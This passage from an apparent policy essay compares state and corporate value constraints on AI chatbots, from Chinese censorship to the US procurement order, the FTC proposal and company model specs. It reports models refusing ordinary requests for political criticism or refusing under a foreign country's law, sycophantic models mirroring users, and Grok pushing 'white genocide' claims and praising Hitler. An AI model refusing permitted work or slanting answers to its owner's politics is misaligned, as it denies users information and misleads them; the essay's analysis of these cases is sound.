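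A model can have a similar effect without any survey, by agreeing with its users. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a system that mirrors every user's stated view reproduces the overall distribution of stated views but never presents anyone with disagreement. In the example, all 900 people who professed support would hear it repeated back to them, including the 250 who didn't mean it. They want models to point out when a view is contested, and to change position when given a good reason rather than when a user insists. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both did this poorly.

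Aiming for the private figure of 65 percent instead would be an improvement, but a list experiment only estimates how many people disagree, so the developer would still lack their arguments. Private opinions may also reflect years of censorship. Some questions shouldn't depend on opinion at all. If the police shot protesters, a model should report that regardless of how many people believe it.

### Persons, cultures and states

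Sorensen and colleagues do not say whose values a model should represent. People within a country hold different values, and their government may not represent them all. This is easy to overlook because pollsters usually survey whole countries. LaCroix argues that a system can pursue its goals accurately and openly and still be misaligned if it serves some of the people it affects at the expense of others. A model that satisfied the Iranian government could be badly misaligned for Iranian women.

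Pluralism could protect individuals, cultures or states. If it protects individuals, users may choose among outlooks, including unpopular ones. If it protects cultures, a community may want AI models that sustain its way of life, even if some members would prefer something else. If it protects states, a government may choose an outlook for everyone in its territory.

Protecting people often requires protecting cultures, because nobody can keep a language or a religion alive alone. A Tibetan who wants to discuss Buddhist ethics in Tibetan needs a model trained on Tibetan texts, which other people have to write and preserve. States have a much weaker claim to protection, since they are often what threatens a culture. If pluralism protected states, it would favour the Chinese government's account of Tibetan life over Tibetans' own.

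Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that individuals and communities should keep the power to decide what an AI system pursues on their behalf. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own deeper goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. By this standard, a retired party member in Wuhan may choose a chatbot that comments on the news from the Communist Party's point of view, just as a Catholic may choose one that follows church teaching, but neither may make that choice for other people.

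The conflict between individuals and cultures is harder to resolve, because majorities can sincerely hold values that harm other people. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites surveys in which roughly 30 percent of adults worldwide consider physical punishment necessary to raise a child properly. It also estimates that well over two billion adults live in countries where the majority rejects homosexuality. Free elections would not eliminate these views, and a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat them in proportion to their popularity.

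Kazeev and Phan also argue that some common preferences are sensible responses to bad institutions. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said it was common to get a job through *wasta*, or personal connections. A father in Beirut may be right to tell his son to find a connection, but a chatbot that gave everyone the same advice would help keep the system going. Silence under a repressive government can likewise be prudent for each person and still leave everybody worse off.

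### The charge that liberal limits are Western

Vladimir Putin has repeatedly accused Western AI of cultural imposition. At a Moscow conference in November 2023, he complained that models trained on Western data reflect parts of "Western ethics, norms of behavior, public policy to which we object" (Daily Journal). In the same speech, he called such models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture (Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’*, 2023). In October 2025 he warned that copying Western technology would bring "technological and ideological dependence" (UNITED24 Media's *Russia bets on sovereign AI to guard culture from Western digital influence*). A month later he said that language models could shape the worldviews of entire countries (TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*) and that having Russian models was a matter of "value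 sovereignty" (Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*).

Chinese state media make a related complaint about double standards. China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) replies to a Guardian article warning Britain against cheap Chinese AI. It lists security failures by American models and points out that organisations can inspect, modify and run many Chinese models themselves. It calls the division into virtuous Western and sinister foreign technology "ideology masquerading as consumer protection". These are fair points about security and openness, but they don't address what the models refuse to discuss.

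Some evidence supports the charge of imposition, since models' output leans towards the views of rich Western societies. But Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training can also move a model away from American opinion. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in several countries, using a measure on which 0 means identically distributed answers. Americans and Japanese people were 0.26 apart. Post-training moved Google's Gemma 7B from 0.33 to 0.51 away from the Japanese and from 0.36 to 0.52 away from the Americans, leaving it further from both peoples than they were from each other. The models tested are now old, and the shift may be partly due to the post-trained model repeatedly choosing the same few answers. Still, the result suggests that models spread a few companies' choices to everybody rather than simply exporting American public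 opinion.

The main reply to the charge is that dissenters belong to the culture too. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) discusses a Russian proposal of March 2026 to protect traditional values by restricting ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It connects the proposal to a military doctrine that treats values as a battlefield, and traces that doctrine to the Kremlin's response to the Bolotnaya protests of 2011 and 2012, in which Russians objected to the conduct of their country's elections. On this account, the government began to treat values as a security matter after its own citizens challenged it.

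Iranian women who refuse to wear a headscarf are as Iranian as the police who arrest them, and many are Muslims. Taiwan shares much of China's language and Confucian heritage and holds free elections. Some dissenters draw on foreign ideas, but so do governments. The Chinese Communist Party took its founding doctrine from Karl Marx, a German who did much of his writing in London. An idea's foreign origin therefore can't be enough to exclude it from a culture.

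This reply shows only that a government cannot justify excluding dissenters by appealing to a culture that is also theirs. The dissenters may not speak for the majority.

Some people look for values that all societies already share. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt, one of Vishwarupe's co-authors, told China's state news agency that nobody should impose a single ethical tradition on the world. *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026) reports his view that people share ideas of what is desirable, and that principles from several traditions have parallels in Confucian thought. Such general agreement is easy to find. China's official list of socialist core values includes democracy and freedom, and few people anywhere object to either word. People disagree about whether citizens may say their government has failed to provide them.

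### Three proposed limits

Kazeev and Phan propose a "non-negotiable floor" as a limit on pluralism. They say a model should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this floor, it should adapt to its users. It can follow local customs and respect differences over questions such as how to weigh the family against the individual.

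Proponents of a minimum standard of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness for AI systems accept that critics may call it a product of the Western Enlightenment. They answer that each part can be judged by something other than its popularity. Accuracy depends on the facts, and competence depends on the results of the advice. A model is honest if what it says matches its own estimate of what is true. Lawfulness, as they define it, depends on whether rules apply predictably and to everyone. This answer is persuasive for accuracy, because a historian in Tehran and one in Toronto can check the same death toll. It is less persuasive for lawfulness, because people disagree about how much predictability is worth when the law is unjust.

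Ball and Hackemann, by contrast, count a use as misuse if it violates human rights or serves a few powerful actors at users' expense. They intend this test for clear cases. They concede that societies differ over where free speech ends and hate speech begins, and that anyone's judgement of such cases, including a scientist's, will reflect their background.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to look for, receive and share information and ideas of any kind, "regardless of frontiers" (text available from EODS, a European election-observation project). Because this right applies across borders, it covers an Iranian who wants to use a foreign AI model and a reader in Berlin who wants to use a Chinese one.

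A state may restrict expression by law, but only to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *General comment No. 34 on Article 19 ICCPR* explains that any restriction must also pass strict tests of necessity and proportionality. The state must show what the threat is and why that particular restriction is needed. A ban on bomb-making instructions easily meets these requirements, but a ban on criticising the ruling party fails because preventing embarrassment to a government is not a permitted ground.

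The treaty had 167 parties by 2011, according to UN News' *UN human rights body criticizes restrictions on free expression* (2011). They include Russia, Iran and North Korea, although North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997. China has signed but never ratified it. The parties accepted the obligation themselves, which weakens the charge of imposition against Article 19 more than against the other two proposals. A defender of Iran's present government could reply that the Shah's government ratified the treaty, but the Islamic Republic has remained a party for more than four decades.

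### Modesty rules and insults to a monarch

Neither Kazeev and Phan nor Ball and Hackemann discuss religious modesty rules, but their criteria give different results when applied to such rules. All three standards would allow a government to order chatbots to suggest modest clothing unless a user asks for something else, because this default resembles other local customs and a woman who wants different advice can get it by asking.

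Suppose next that the government forbids chatbots to discuss whether headscarves should be compulsory. Under Ball and Hackemann's test this is misuse, because it denies people information about a law that governs their daily lives. The ban also fails under Article 19. The government could cite public morals, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, holds that such limits cannot come from a single tradition and must not discriminate. Under Kazeev and Phan's floor, however, the chatbot may stay silent. They count a refusal as meeting every constraint, though it makes the chatbot less useful, and ask developers to disclose the legal reason where the law lets them.

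The government might also order chatbots to say that all Muslim scholars agree that women must cover their hair. The floor is strongest against this order, because the claim is false and no law can change that. It is weaker against an order to say that uncovered women are immoral, because no factual benchmark can test that claim. Kazeev and Phan are inconsistent about such values. In one passage they leave questions without an external benchmark to local adaptation, as long as the answer respects the floor. In another they exclude views on gender roles because those views have no such benchmark. A developer could cite the first passage to include the statement about uncovered women, or the second to leave it out.

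Thailand punishes insults to its monarch with up to 15 years in prison. In its official interpretation of Article 19, the UN Human Rights Committee expresses concern about such lèse-majesté laws. It states that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism and that insult alone cannot justify a penalty. UN News adds that defamation laws should not punish people more severely merely because of whom they criticised. A king still has the same protection as anyone else against a false accusation of theft. A Thai chatbot could therefore refuse to falsely accuse him of a crime, but the state could not properly forbid it to help with a satirical poem about his spending.

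| Rule for chatbots | Kazeev and Phan's floor | Ball and Hackemann's test | Article 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest modest clothing unless asked otherwise | Allowed | Not misuse | Allowed |
| Never discuss compulsory headscarves | Silence allowed, with disclosure where lawful | Misuse | Violation |
| Say that all Muslim scholars agree | Forbidden | Misuse | Violation |
| Never insult the monarch | Silence allowed, with disclosure where lawful | Misuse | Violation, except for false and damaging claims |

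Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives the clearest guidance on the monarch because the UN Human Rights Committee has already considered laws against insulting one. But the treaty binds states, which must refrain from censorship and, according to the Committee, protect people from private actors who would impair their freedom of expression. It does not oblige a company to write a poem about a king, and a company's own duties are a separate matter.

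### When the law is the censor

A floor that includes lawfulness seems to fail where it is most needed, because a lawful model will not explain what happened in 1989 if Chinese law forbids it. Kazeev and Phan anticipate this objection. They say they value the rule of law as predictable and equal treatment, and do not demand obedience to every statute. Their main concern is that AI should not help people forge evidence, pay bribes or otherwise escape the rules that everyone else follows.

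By that definition, Chinese censorship does fall below the floor in one respect, because the rule against harming the nation's image is too vague to be predictable. But the government could fix this by publishing a complete list of forbidden names and applying it equally to every company. The censorship would then be more predictable but no less severe, so predictability alone is not enough to distinguish good laws from bad ones.

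Kazeev and Phan rely instead on a distinction between laws that require a model to leave something out and laws that require it to say something false. They put Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some search results about themselves removed, in the first group. For laws in that group, they recommend reading the law as narrowly as possible and telling users that a legal rule affected the answer. If the law forbids telling users, they say the developer should publish a general description of the restrictions that apply in each country.

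This groups together two different kinds of law. European law lets a person protect his privacy by asking a search engine to remove an old story about his debts, and the story usually remains on the newspaper's site. When a government removes mentions of a massacre from every chatbot, it is protecting itself and tries to leave no other copy. The two cases also differ under Article 19, which allows restrictions that protect other people's rights but has no exception for protecting a government's image.

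Disclosure also works worst where censorship is most severe. A developer in London could publish a list of the subjects it avoids in Thailand, but it would probably be illegal for a developer in Beijing to publish a list of everything it had removed about 1989.

China's rules also restrict silence, because the national standard limits how many questions about the country's politics and history a model may decline. An honest answer about a famine that the government caused may be illegal, and a model that refuses too many questions would fail the test. That leaves a partial answer or the official account. Kazeev and Phan accept that where a law compels false statements, no answer can satisfy their floor, and that developers must "either obey or leave the market".

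A minimum standard that mentions only "lawfulness" also doesn't settle whose law counts. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws when it refused a request from a user in Australia, which has no such law. A narrow reading of Thai law would have confined the refusal to Thailand. But a cautious company could also meet the standard by obeying every country's laws everywhere, which would let the most restrictive government decide what all users may ask.

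One fix would be to replace lawfulness with two narrower requirements. Models should not help people commit fraud, bribery or violence, and a law that restricts information should count only if it passes the tests in Article 19. The requirements of accuracy and honesty could stay as they are. The revised floor would allow bans on bomb instructions, protect private individuals, and disregard laws against criticising a king or a party. It would also make the conflict with some governments explicit, since a developer in Beijing could follow it only by breaking Chinese law.

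## How do value constraints set by democracies and companies differ?

An official in Beijing could fairly ask why critics single out China's rules. Every model reflects somebody's values, because somebody has to choose the training text, instruct the raters and decide what the model refuses. Elected governments press developers too. Ball and Hackemann report growing pressure from the Trump administration on American companies, for example to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from their models. A few unelected executives in San Francisco also decide how a chatbot discusses abortion or the war in Gaza with people all over the world, whereas the Chinese government at least governs the people whose chatbots it regulates.

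Much of this is true. Ball and Hackemann themselves name companies as well as governments among those who could misuse alignment methods, and a company can change its own model without asking anyone. But an independent newspaper differs from a party newspaper even though both have editors. To compare constraints on AI, it helps to know who imposed each one, what it forbids, and what people who dislike it can do about it.

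### Models that the US government buys

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

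The order gives examples of the outputs it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another answered that a user should not "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Many people who dislike the order would agree that these were bad outputs.

However, the order is less neutral than its principles. It names only one ideology, DEI, and none that the administration's supporters favour. Its description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which researchers study and dispute. A developer hoping for a contract could reasonably conclude that officials would scrutinise an answer about racism more closely than one about patriotism.

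The order binds agencies and, through their contracts, suppliers, but it does not bind private use. Its opening section says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models sold to private customers work. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't correct the fault within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out the detailed requirements. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Suppliers must provide their usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. For some uses, an agency may also ask about hidden instructions, the outputs that filters block, and any changes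 the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. For example, a supplier offering a model built on Qwen might have to explain anything it knows about what Alibaba did to satisfy Chinese regulators.

The memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also exempts models that agencies obtain free under an open-source licence, but advises agencies to check them before use. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

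Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting suppliers evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. China's standard, by contrast, sets minimum numbers of test questions and pass marks. Loose enforcement makes the American principles less useful for catching bias, but it also gives officials less control over what a model says. Private users could still notice an effect, because separate versions of a model cost money and a company that changed its model to win a federal contract might sell the changed version to everyone.

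### A proposal that would reach private products

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The proposal concerns every company that markets AI systems, whether or not the government is a customer.

The proposal relies on an existing law that forbids companies from misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The FTC reasons that AI companies have led users to expect accurate answers that serve the users' own purposes, so a company that secretly trains its model to serve an ideological purpose deceives them. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, quotes the commission's example of a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct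 "historical injustices". Mistakes that result from the technology's limits don't count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model is designed to do, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

Arnold & Porter warn that the policy could also reach businesses that adapt someone else's model. In its announcement, the FTC also accused Colorado of coercing companies into altering their models' output to advance the state's "ideological objectives", and argued that federal law overrides Colorado's AI law wherever the two conflict. Colorado's law is meant to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring and lending.

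The proposal is not in force. Public comment closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the official record still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would not be a new law. According to another law firm's analysis, BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026), a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The statement would affect companies only through investigations and lawsuits under the existing Act.

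There is a good case for some rule of this kind. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for legal, financial and medical questions. Users seldom notice a slanted answer, so they can't protect themselves by complaining or switching to another system. A duty to disclose deliberate slant would help them, and it could apply to a Chinese company that sold Americans a model trained to describe a detention camp as a training centre.

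Critics object that the government would decide which slants to pursue. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argued in its comment to the FTC that developers make editorial decisions when they choose what a model may write. The First Amendment's protection of free speech covers such decisions by newspapers, broadcasters and social media platforms. The ACLU relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not regulate private speech to balance public debate. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, describes the proposal as a "prior restraint", meaning a restriction on speech before it takes place, and argues that the required disclaimers would force companies to speak.

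Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is pursuing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. The ACLU accepts that the government may regulate what companies do with AI, such as rejecting job applicants because of their race. The dispute is over models that write about politics and history, where key terms such as "accuracy", "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" have no clear definition. This commission and a later one could therefore investigate models for opposite reasons, such as discussing racism too much or too little.

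### Germany's ban on Holocaust denial

Some democracies restrict content more directly. Section 130 of Germany's criminal code sets a penalty of a fine or up to five years in prison for publicly denying, approving of or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the peace. The law predates chatbots and doesn't mention them. It applies to private people and companies, but only to what they state publicly, so it would cover a chatbot that posts on social media more clearly than one answering a single user. Any company that operates in Germany has a strong reason to keep its model from denying the Holocaust.

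Germany, like China, uses criminal law to control what people say about history, and many Americans who care about free speech oppose such laws. But the German law forbids people to deny the Holocaust, while the refusals of Chinese models help to conceal a massacre. Germans may also criticise the law, campaign for its repeal and challenge it in court. In 2018 the Constitutional Court upheld one conviction for denying the genocide and, on the same day, overturned another for playing it down, because the lower courts had not shown a threat to public peace. The law also protects the memory of people whom an earlier German government murdered, not the reputation of the present government.

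### Values chosen by companies

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and it means that a model should work out what people are trying to achieve, including in situations their instructions don't cover.

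The Spec sets out a chain of command for handling conflicting instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. An airline could therefore limit its chatbot to questions about flights, but neither the airline nor its passengers could override OpenAI's boundaries.

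On politics, OpenAI's stated position is far from the Chinese one. When the company announced an earlier version of its Model Spec in February 2025, it embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should help people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes that version's statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". By that standard, a chatbot's refusal to discuss the 1989 protests is a political position.

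Publishing an aim does not guarantee that a model will follow it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report on the October update, notes that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the changes. In the Oversight Board's tests, GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests for flyers and poems criticising a government, whether or not the government was repressive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not show what a model should do in difficult cases, which are common among political requests.

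Anthropic trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version lists Claude's values and explains the reasons for them. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. That is an unusual limit for a company to place on itself. But Anthropic can rewrite the document whenever it likes, and no outside body has the authority to stop it.

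xAI's chatbot Grok shows how quickly one owner can change a model's politics. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone changed soon afterwards. In May 2025 it began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Ball and Hackemann count this as a deliberate realignment to promote Musk's politics. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started to publish those instructions. In July, after xAI had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the chatbot praised Hitler, and the company removed the line and apologised.

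An earlier episode resembles state censorship more closely. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused President Donald Trump or Musk, then one of his senior advisers, of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. Users could find the instruction because Grok repeated it when they asked. If xAI had trained the preference into the model instead, users might never have discovered it.

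### Public input

Companies have tried to answer the complaint that nobody elected them by asking people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Researchers then trained one small model on each version. The two performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias. Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from this project and added it to the constitution of its commercial models.

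OpenAI's efforts have also been modest. Maginative mentions a pilot study in which more than 1,000 users gave feedback on the February 2025 Spec. Later that year OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 more people from various countries. It found that they mostly agreed with the document, changed some passages where they didn't, and turned down other suggestions. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

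In all these projects, the public gave advice but the company made the decisions. A thousand participants are enough to reveal a gap in a document, but they can't authorise a company to set values for a billion users. Consultation alone also doesn't distinguish companies or democracies from the Chinese government, which published a draft of its 2023 rules for comment and softened several provisions in the final version. People commenting on that draft could ask for easier compliance, but they could not safely ask for the right to criticise the Communist Party. The ACLU, by contrast, told the FTC under its own name that regulating developers' editorial choices raised serious constitutional concerns.

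### The constraints side by side

| Constraint | Who authorised it? | Is it public? | Can courts strike it down? | May critics speak? | Can users switch? | Does it shield rulers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules | Seven unelected government bodies | Rules yes, keyword lists no | Not in practice | No | Only to models under the same rules | Yes |
| Russia's law | A parliament chosen without free elections | Yes | Not in practice | At risk of prosecution | Yes, but a proposal would restrict foreign models | Through other laws |
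| US purchasing order | An elected president | Yes | Yes | Yes | Private users can | No |
| FTC proposal | Two commissioners, by 2–0 | Yes | Yes, if the FTC acts on it | Yes | No, it would cover every seller | Not in its wording |
| German ban on Holocaust denial | An elected parliament | Yes | Yes | Yes, including about the ban | No, it covers every service | No |
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | The companies | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
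| Grok's instructions | xAI | Since May 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Briefly, in February 2025 |

Companies have a weak claim to be authorised to set value constraints. An unelected ministry can at least claim to act for a country, whereas OpenAI acts for its owners and customers. The objection from Beijing is right on this point, and better consultation would only partly answer it.

Courts do little to correct this. The First Amendment limits the government, so it protects a company's choice of values from officials but gives users no right to a fairer answer. Users can sue over fraud or injury, but a judge would not strike out a clause of the Model Spec for being politically one-sided.

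Users' main protection against a company's constraints is that they can switch to a competitor. In the Oversight Board's tests, Grok 4 Fast wrote all the flyers and poems about repressive governments, so users could have turned to Grok when Claude refused. But a Chinese user who switches from DeepSeek to Qwen is still subject to the same political rules. Refusals therefore do much less damage when they come from one company than when every company is required to make them.

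This protection depends on there being several companies with different values. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, propose polycentric governance, with "many legitimate centers of oversight" instead of a single moral chokepoint. The present market is some way from that because a handful of firms make the leading models, and it would move further away if one government could press them all in the same direction. This is partly why the FTC proposal worries critics more than the purchasing order does. A company can keep its values by refusing to sell to the government, but it can't opt out of consumer law.

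American courts can restrain that sort of pressure. The ACLU cites recent federal rulings in California and Hawaii that the First Amendment protects political speech generated with AI. But a ruling does not always end the pressure. Techdirt, a technology news site openly hostile to the FTC's leadership, reported in June 2026 that the commission had sued a transgender health charity one month after a federal court found its investigation of the charity unconstitutional. Even a company with the money and lawyers to win such a case might prefer to avoid it by quietly changing its model.

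The clearest difference, in the last column, is that China's rules in practice shield the people who wrote them, while the American order, the German ban and the two company documents do not. This matters more than whether a rule restricts speech at all, because a ban on criticising the government also makes it harder for people to get rid of the ban.

### Cases that fall between the two groups

Elected governments sometimes try to shield themselves from criticism. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had described the policies of Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, as fascist. An Indian minister said the answer broke the law, and the government soon instructed companies to get its permission before releasing models that were still unreliable. It dropped the permission requirement about two weeks later, after developers and investors protested. V-Dem classes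 India as an autocracy, but people there could object publicly and change the policy. The instruction initially seemed similar to China's rules, but by the end of March the episode seemed like an ordinary democratic dispute.

Authoritarian governments also make rules that democracies would accept. China requires developers to test for discrimination and bars AI companions from encouraging suicide. China and Colorado want developers to take some of the same precautions against discrimination, while the US federal government calls Colorado's version ideological. The type of government therefore doesn't determine whether a particular rule is good, but it does affect what happens to a bad one. Colorado's legislature, for example, has already revised its law after criticism.

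The United States' answer in the table's last column could change from "no" to "yes" for one company's users without any change to the text of its policies. The FTC's proposal does not protect the president from criticism, but an official who wanted to protect the president could open an investigation into a model whose answers about the president seemed "ideological", and the company might settle. Critics could still report this and a court could still stop it, so the country would not be in China's position.

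Foreign censorship can also reach people through products made in a democracy. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the FTC's proposal, whose examples are all hypothetical except one, with refusals that the Oversight Board measured. The Board tested ten models, eight of them American, and they refused 45 percent of requests for material criticising China's government or its leaders. If a company had secretly trained its model to avoid offending Beijing, American users would be getting answers shaped by a political aim without knowing it, which is the kind of deception the FTC describes. Nobody has shown that any company did this. The budget office's memo lets federal agencies ask their suppliers whether they changed a model to comply with a foreign government's regulations, but ordinary users have no equivalent right to an answer.

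## What should developers do when a government demands value constraints?

A developer should refuse to make a model state falsehoods for a government or help that government find its critics. If the developer accepts any other political restriction, it should apply the restriction only in the country whose law requires it, and tell users there about it. OpenAI has published commitments that come fairly close to this, but the strongest ones cover only the products it offers directly to consumers.

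Governments can make demands without passing laws. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups, lists five kinds of government intervention in AI: hard governance, soft governance, investment, procurement and informal influence. A ministry can write a condition into a contract, a state fund can buy a stake in the developer, and an official can phone an executive. A phone call may leave no document behind, so the initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sensibly advises companies to keep their own records of such interventions.

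### Four ways to respond

Suppose a government tells a foreign developer that its chatbot must not discuss a police shooting of protesters. The developer has four main options:

| Option | Who bears the cost? | Does the constraint cross the border? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and leave the market | The developer loses sales, and local users lose the model | No |
| Comply only for users inside the country | Local users lose information, and the developer maintains a second version | Not if the developer applies it by location |
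| Comply everywhere | Every user loses information | Yes |
| Supply a model that a local partner adapts | Local users lose information, and the developer loses control | Only if people abroad use the partner's version |

The main objection to leaving is that people in the country may then have only the state's model. This objection is weaker in China, where a foreign chatbot that obeyed the rules would provide little political information that registered services don't already. If the developer left a small country with no good model of its own, users would lose more, but so would the government. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) notes that only a few countries can develop leading models and that most want to adapt an existing one. Such a government needs a supplier, so threatening to leave gives a developer some bargaining power until a competitor accepts the government's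 terms.

If a developer complies only inside the country, people there can still use the chatbot for homework, code and medical questions. However, the developer is then censoring for the government, and the better the chatbot is at everything else, the more attractive the censored service becomes. The developer also has to decide how to identify users in the country. If it applied an Iranian restriction to everyone who wrote in Persian, it would also restrict Iranian exiles in Los Angeles.

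Local users also face a risk to their privacy. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes "reverse searches", in which the police start with a particular prompt rather than a known suspect and ask a company who entered it. American investigators used this method to identify a ChatGPT user in a child safety case. Another government could use it to find everyone who asked about the shooting. A company can't hand over records it never kept, so a developer should decide what to store before it enters such a market.

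Applying the government's constraints in every country is the cheapest option to operate, but it is also the hardest to defend because the government has no authority over a user in Australia. A company is unlikely to announce this policy, but it could adopt it unintentionally by training a restriction into a model it offers in every country.

A local partner lets the developer earn money without choosing the restrictions. But the developer still makes the restricted model possible, and it may have little say over what the partner does next. If the partner sold the adapted model to schools in neighbouring countries, pupils there would get the restrictions too.

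### The precedent of social media

Social media companies have dealt with similar demands for years. One of their methods is geo-blocking, which hides a post only from users in the country that prohibits it. The Oversight Board considers this less restrictive than removing the post worldwide.

In a case about the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, the Kurdish militant leader, the Board also recommended that Meta notify users when it removed their posts after a government request. Meta implemented this in 2024 and published evidence that the notices reached users. The evidence is Meta's own, but it suggests that even a very large service can provide such notices where the law allows them.

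Geo-blocking is harder to apply to a model than to a post. A company that removes a post knows which item it removed and why, but a model generates a new answer each time. If developers have trained a restriction into the model's parameters, they can't switch it off for users in other countries or reliably tell which refusals it caused. The model's own explanation of a refusal may be wrong.

A filter or hidden instruction avoids much of this difficulty, because the developer can vary it by country. When a filter blocks an answer, it can record the rule it applied and display a notice that a person wrote. Developers should therefore keep legally required restrictions out of training where they can. Some governments won't accept this, since filters are easier to get around. To pass China's tests, for example, a developer would have to restrict the model itself, preferably using a separate copy.

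### OpenAI's published policy

OpenAI aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase of its national partnerships programme, according to its page on OpenAI for Countries. In Estonia, it is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. In February 2026, OpenAI published the limits it sets on such adaptations.

OpenAI applies some limits wherever people use its models. It promises not to let the models enable persecution, mass surveillance or terrorism, and not to let people use them for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. It also promises to protect users' privacy.

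OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Adapting such a product to a country may change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected answer must say what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

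These promises partly conflict, because an answer about police violence that leaves out a shooting does not present a balanced set of facts. The notice reduces the harm by letting the user know to look elsewhere. But a government that wants to hide the shooting has a reason to ban the notice too, since it reveals that there is something to look for.

OpenAI's promises for consumer products may also not cover a chatbot that a ministry or local company runs on its technology. Only the general limits would then apply, and a chatbot that politely repeats the official view of a protest might not break any of them. OpenAI published these promises and limits before it reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026.

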